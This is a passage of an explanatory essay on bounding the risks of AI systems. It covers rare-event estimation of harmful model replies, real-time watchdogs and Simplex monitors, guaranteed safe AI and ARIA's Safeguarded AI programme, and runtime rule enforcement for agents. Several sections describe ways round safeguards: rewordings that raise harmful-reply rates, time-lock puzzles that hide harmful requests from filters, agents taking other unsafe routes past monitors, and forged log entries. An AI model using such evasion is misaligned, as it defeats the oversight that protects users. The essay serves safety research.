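Suppose the tested model has only one harmful reply, with a probability of one in 10,000, and the sampling model gives that reply half the time. About 250 of 500 samples are then harmful. Each harmful sample counts for 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, which matches the true probability. If the 500 replies were drawn directly from the tested model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

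The researchers sampled from altered versions of each tested model, which requires access to the model's weights. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

They checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which are too few to test such small probabilities. One harmful reply in 10,000 is consistent with a true probability between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800. The comparison also left out every question for which direct sampling found no harmful replies. The evidence is better for probabilities near one in 1,000, where the 95% interval from direct sampling runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

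Estimates that needed less computation let the researchers study the effect of wording, using the 25 rewordings of each question from the forecast described earlier. Another model had written these without trying to get round the safety training. Rewording a question often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

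The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers also drew 100 replies directly for each of 100 questions. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of the questions with the original wording and 31% with the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 11% to 61%. An accurate estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for other prompts with the same meaning.

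### Estimates that do not need an example

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to prompts instead of replies. They estimated how often random prompts make a small model choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model up to 65,536 times. The importance sampling methods filled the prompts with tokens that raise the target token's score, then corrected for this with the same ratio p/q.

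Their main alternative uses the numbers inside the network just before its output. It splits each prompt's numbers into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This would give more than four billion artificial cases from 65,536 prompts. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. A developer would not know these probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines parts tended to overestimate.

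The same paper adds a method that works in stages, like subset simulation, but searches the network's activations instead of prompts. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. The method that recombines parts scored better when the scoring heavily penalised estimates that were too low, so developers who mainly fear missing a danger might prefer it. Neither method gives a certified bound, and both may count internal states that no real prompt would produce.

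Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, so the estimate would be zero. But the hashes behave like random numbers, so each one should have a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which can be estimated without a search.

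Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives its average output as 0.399, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, they approximate the distribution of each layer's values and use it to approximate the next layer's. This is similar to bound propagation, but with distributions in place of ranges. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computing. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

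These untrained networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. The proved accuracy is an average over random networks, so the estimate for any one network could be further off. The researchers work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the approach still needs, among other things, a way to handle real inputs, such as the prompts that ChatGPT receives.

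### Why an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

Importance sampling gives unbiased estimates, which would be correct on average over many repetitions. But a developer usually makes the estimate only once, and a single estimate can be far too low.

Suppose the tested model in the earlier example has a second harmful reply, with a probability of 9 in 10,000, and the sampling model gives that reply once in 10,000 times. The true probability of a harmful reply is then 1 in 1,000. With 500 samples, there is a 95% chance of missing the second reply. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 5% of cases, the second reply usually appears once and gets a weight of 9, which makes the estimate about 18 times too high. These errors cancel out on average, so the expected estimate is exactly right even though almost no single estimate is close.

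This problem is not visible in the samples. About 250 of them are harmful and all have the same weight, so a confidence interval calculated from their spread would be narrow and wrong. Repeating the estimate twenty times with new samples would have a 63% chance of exposing the problem. The actual results also include suspicious figures. For one question, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Zero must be too low, because every possible reply has some probability under ordinary sampling.

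A better sampling model reduces the risk but cannot remove it. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that makes some replies more common must make others rarer, and the harmful replies could be among the rarer ones. So without an assumption about which replies are harmful, a clean sample from the sampling model cannot prove a tighter upper limit on their probability than the rule of three gives for a direct sample of the same size.

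A developer could report both a bound from direct sampling and an estimate from importance sampling. If none of 10,000 replies sampled directly from the model is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies to that prompt is 0.03%, assuming a reliable judge. The importance sampling estimate may be much lower. Repeated runs can provide a confidence interval for it, but the interval is valid only if the sampling model readily produces every important kind of harmful reply.

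In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is unusually hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story short, had the model write a new ending, and favoured versions with extreme scores. They calculated confidence intervals by recomputing the estimate on random selections from their own samples, which cannot reveal a kind of story that the search never reached. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study events with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Finding no such event in 8 million direct samples would show only that its probability is below about one in 2.7 million.

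## Enforcing limits on actions while a system runs

Real-time engineers use estimates, but an estimate can be wrong, so they also limit what a program can do while it runs and decide in advance what happens when it reaches the limit. The same approach can bound a neural network's actions without requiring anyone to analyse the network.

### Budgets, watchdogs and less critical work

A time budget limits how long a task may use the processor. The operating system stops the task when the time is up, so an infinite loop in one program cannot hold up the others. Similarly, a token limit stops a language model's reply when it reaches a set length.

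A watchdog timer also covers faults that freeze the operating system. It is a hardware counter that restarts the computer if the software doesn't reset the counter before it runs out. If a computer resets a 50-millisecond watchdog every 10 milliseconds and then freezes, the restart begins at most 50 milliseconds later. The computer controls nothing while it restarts, so the aircraft or car has to operate without it until the restart finishes.

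*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) compared the budgets in three avionics systems with measured running times. In one system, the budgets averaged 21% above the longest measured times. In the other two, they averaged 34% and 72% above, excluding a few extreme cases.

A larger budget is safer but leaves less time for other tasks. Vestal therefore gives each task several WCET estimates, one for each level of assurance from A to D. An error in a level-A task might cause the loss of the aircraft, while an error in a level-D task is at worst an inconvenience. To guarantee that a task meets its deadline, engineers use the estimates for that task's level, both for the task itself and for every task that can delay it.

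In Vestal's example, a level-B task runs every 2 milliseconds and takes at most 1 millisecond by the level-B estimate, or 2 by the more cautious level-A estimate. A level-A task runs every 4 milliseconds and takes at most 1. If the level-B task has priority, the analysis of the level-A task has to assume that the level-B task uses all the processor time. If the level-A task has priority, it finishes within 1 millisecond, and the level-B task finishes within 2, just in time. If the level-B task overruns, only that task is late. With this analysis, and sometimes a change of schedule, the three avionics systems could take on 11%, 42% and 59% more work than a conventional analysis allowed.

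Vestal's method does not drop any work, but later models do. Suppose a flight-control task usually takes 4 milliseconds and has a safe bound of 7, while a map display takes 5. Both must finish within 10 milliseconds, and flight control runs first. Normally the two take 9 milliseconds in total. If flight control is still running after 4, the system drops the display, and flight control finishes by 7 at the latest. A plan based on the safe bound alone would have to allow 12 milliseconds for both tasks, so it would need a faster processor to meet the deadline.

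In the classic models, a single overrun suspends all the less critical tasks. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *Utilization-Based Scheduling of Flexible Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Tasks*, call this impractical and instead reduce the less critical work gradually. Burns and Davis (2026) review research on such models in the 114-page *Mixed Criticality Systems*. Practice is simpler, at least in the open-source hypervisors (programs that let several operating systems share one computer) examined in *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026). These hypervisors mostly rely on fixed cores, fixed time windows and fixed priorities.

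### A simple controller in reserve

An aircraft can fly without a map display but not without a controller, so the Simplex design has two controllers. A complex one normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers have verified takes over if the complex one is about to make the system unsafe.

A monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Before each step, the monitor computes the states that the complex controller's next command could lead to. It allows the command if all of them are recoverable, and otherwise hands control to the simple controller in the current state, which is still recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes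 a version called black-box Simplex, whose monitor needs to look only about two steps ahead.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft uses a similar idea, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The system pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16. In one incident retold by SOFREP, a military news site, a student's aircraft was diving at 652 knots while the instructor called for the student to pull up. The system began the recovery at 8,760 feet.

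Air Combat Command reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. The rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.18% under the test conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they do not give a success rate. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, so it does not limit everything the pilot might do.

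### Braking in time

A simple case shows what such a monitor can guarantee for a neural network. Suppose that a network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect after a delay of 0.5 seconds. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the car needs

v × t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

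A monitor that brakes when the gap falls to 50 metres stops the car in time, whatever the network outputs. Proving this takes only one line of arithmetic about the brakes, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. Bak and Tran, by contrast, had to run the ACAS Xu networks on millions of cases for their closed-loop proof.

The calculation assumes the car does not speed up during the delay. If the network can still accelerate at 3 m/s² in that half second, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and needs 56.6 metres to stop. A safe monitor has to allow for the worst command the network can give before the brakes act.

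The delay must also include the monitor's own worst-case running time. For example, the half second might consist of 0.1 seconds between checks, 0.15 for the monitor's program and 0.25 for the brakes. If the program takes 0.35 seconds instead, the car needs 54 metres to stop, and with only 50 available it hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. A tool like aiT is well suited to a small program with limited loops on a predictable processor, but a monitor that depends on heavier software is harder to bound. The scan matcher took about 0.55 seconds longer on Takano's slowest constructed input than on any scan from the real drive, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 11 metres in that time.

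The other assumptions are about the road and the sensors. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop. The sensors also have to detect the obstacle. If a second neural network does that, its errors can make the bound unsafe, even though the driving network's errors cannot.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems, using a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the braking example, the world model consists of the laws of motion and the figures for the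 brakes, the specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle, and the verifier is the arithmetic.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the world model's assumptions during the drive, and a backup system with a smaller set of rules for when those assumptions fail.

They acknowledge that the world model may be wrong, and suggest including the chance of error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in practice with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, and 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

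People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring the proof to cover it all. Abstract interpretation works on the same principle and can be overly cautious for the same reason. Suppose a pedestrian may move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The car in the example takes 4.5 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 13.5 metres. To keep its guarantee at the speed in the example, the car would have to brake for anyone ahead within 13.5 metres of its path, so it could only drive very slowly on a city street.

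### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the other risks.

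Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats are even harder to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body over years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is hard to model because nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's reply, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

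Ammann replies that a model can be safe without being exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, suggests a simpler approach in the comments on Ammann's post. A machine that makes DNA could make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The proof would then only have to show that the machine follows the list, because the board would judge which sequences are safe.

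An AI that can manipulate people poses a different problem, because the danger may lie in how it words a correct answer. Ammann proposes using such a system only where a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one. The system can then give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. A commenter asked how much economically valuable work this would allow. Work that involves prose probably seldom has a single correct answer, and Ammann agrees that the framework does not suit chatbots. Electrical grids and supply chains are more promising because people understand them better.

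Harm is also difficult to define. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but a system that optimises hard for it may satisfy it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues' main reply is that other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of the goal. They add that a specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for its parts. For example, "the car hits nobody" is easier to state than the criteria for correctly recognising a pedestrian in an image.

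### What became of the proposal

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the idea. Dalrymple was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified "gatekeepers".

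In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the plan, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

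Ammann has since become director. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on having AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. This has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But verifying software is a much narrower goal than bounding what a powerful AI does to the world. The possible applications still include a main controller with a monitor and a backup.

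### What filters cannot guarantee

Developers of language models often check text instead of physical actions, with one filter for the prompt and another for the reply. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no efficient filter of this kind can work for every possible model if certain cryptographic methods are secure.

Their main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One type requires squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If the starting number is 2 and the divisor is 77, ten squarings give 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use this to skip most of the steps. Everyone else has to do them one after another. The maker still needs only a moment when the divisor is hundreds of digits long and the puzzle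 requires billions of squarings.

An attacker can lock a harmful request in such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in ordinary text. The attacker has a language model write the text, but replaces the random numbers used for sampling with the digits of the puzzle, so the result looks like any other prompt. A model that can recover the digits and has time to solve the puzzle then finds the request. A filter that finishes in much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

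Two further theorems also cover slower filters, as long as they run in time polynomial in the input's length. One assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, but it requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key. The other assumes secure public-key encryption and needs no shared secret. A fourth theorem, again based on time-lock puzzles, shows that for every model there is another, about as fast, whose replies are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's replies, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

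The theorems show that such models can exist but don't establish that today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorems rule out a guarantee that a filter will work regardless of the model behind it. The braking monitor has such a guarantee because it only compares a distance with 50 metres. Ball and colleagues note that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

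### Rules for software agents

A monitor has something more definite to check when an agent works through software tools than when it writes prose. Suppose a customer-service agent may refund at most $100 per order and $1,000 per day. If the payment system enforces both limits, the agent cannot pay out more than $1,000 a day, even if a customer persuades it to try. Without the daily limit, the agent could refund $100 on each of a thousand orders in a day without breaking the per-order limit.

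Several systems now enforce more elaborate rules. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), developers write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and an action runs only if it satisfies the rules. The paper proves that the check matches the rules' formal meaning. Agents corrected 48 blocked actions when the system told them which rule they had broken and gave them a hint, compared with 34 when it only refused. Four of five models also completed more tasks with this feedback. *Soteria* (2026) also verifies a plan in advance, so that an agent has a way to continue after a blocked action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends such rules to groups of agents that pass information to each other.

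Blocking bad actions does not ensure that the work gets done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies. In one of them, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for this and most of the field's other main findings as weak, since each rests on one or two studies.

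A monitor also needs reliable information. A rule that confidential data must not leave the company works only if the log records where each piece of data came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that what the log records matters as much as how expressive the rules are. Some rules depend on parts of the log that an attacker can write to, so an attacker might make a confidential file look public, and the monitor would correctly apply the rule to false information.

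### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

Rules can conflict or leave gaps, so they need checking too. The main policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. *Tether* uses a language model to write Lean proofs that seven safety properties hold after any sequence of permitted actions, however long. When a property is false, the model searches for a sequence that violates it.

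Long proofs of this kind used to take experts months or years, but AI has greatly reduced that work. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes them, because a small checking program verifies every step. But the checker cannot detect a mistranslated rule, so it can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though newer models may do better.

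Ammann's thesis argues that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the braking monitor, such a tool might show a lorry following 10 metres behind the car. The specification covers only the obstacle ahead, so the proof still holds even if the car brakes and the lorry hits it.
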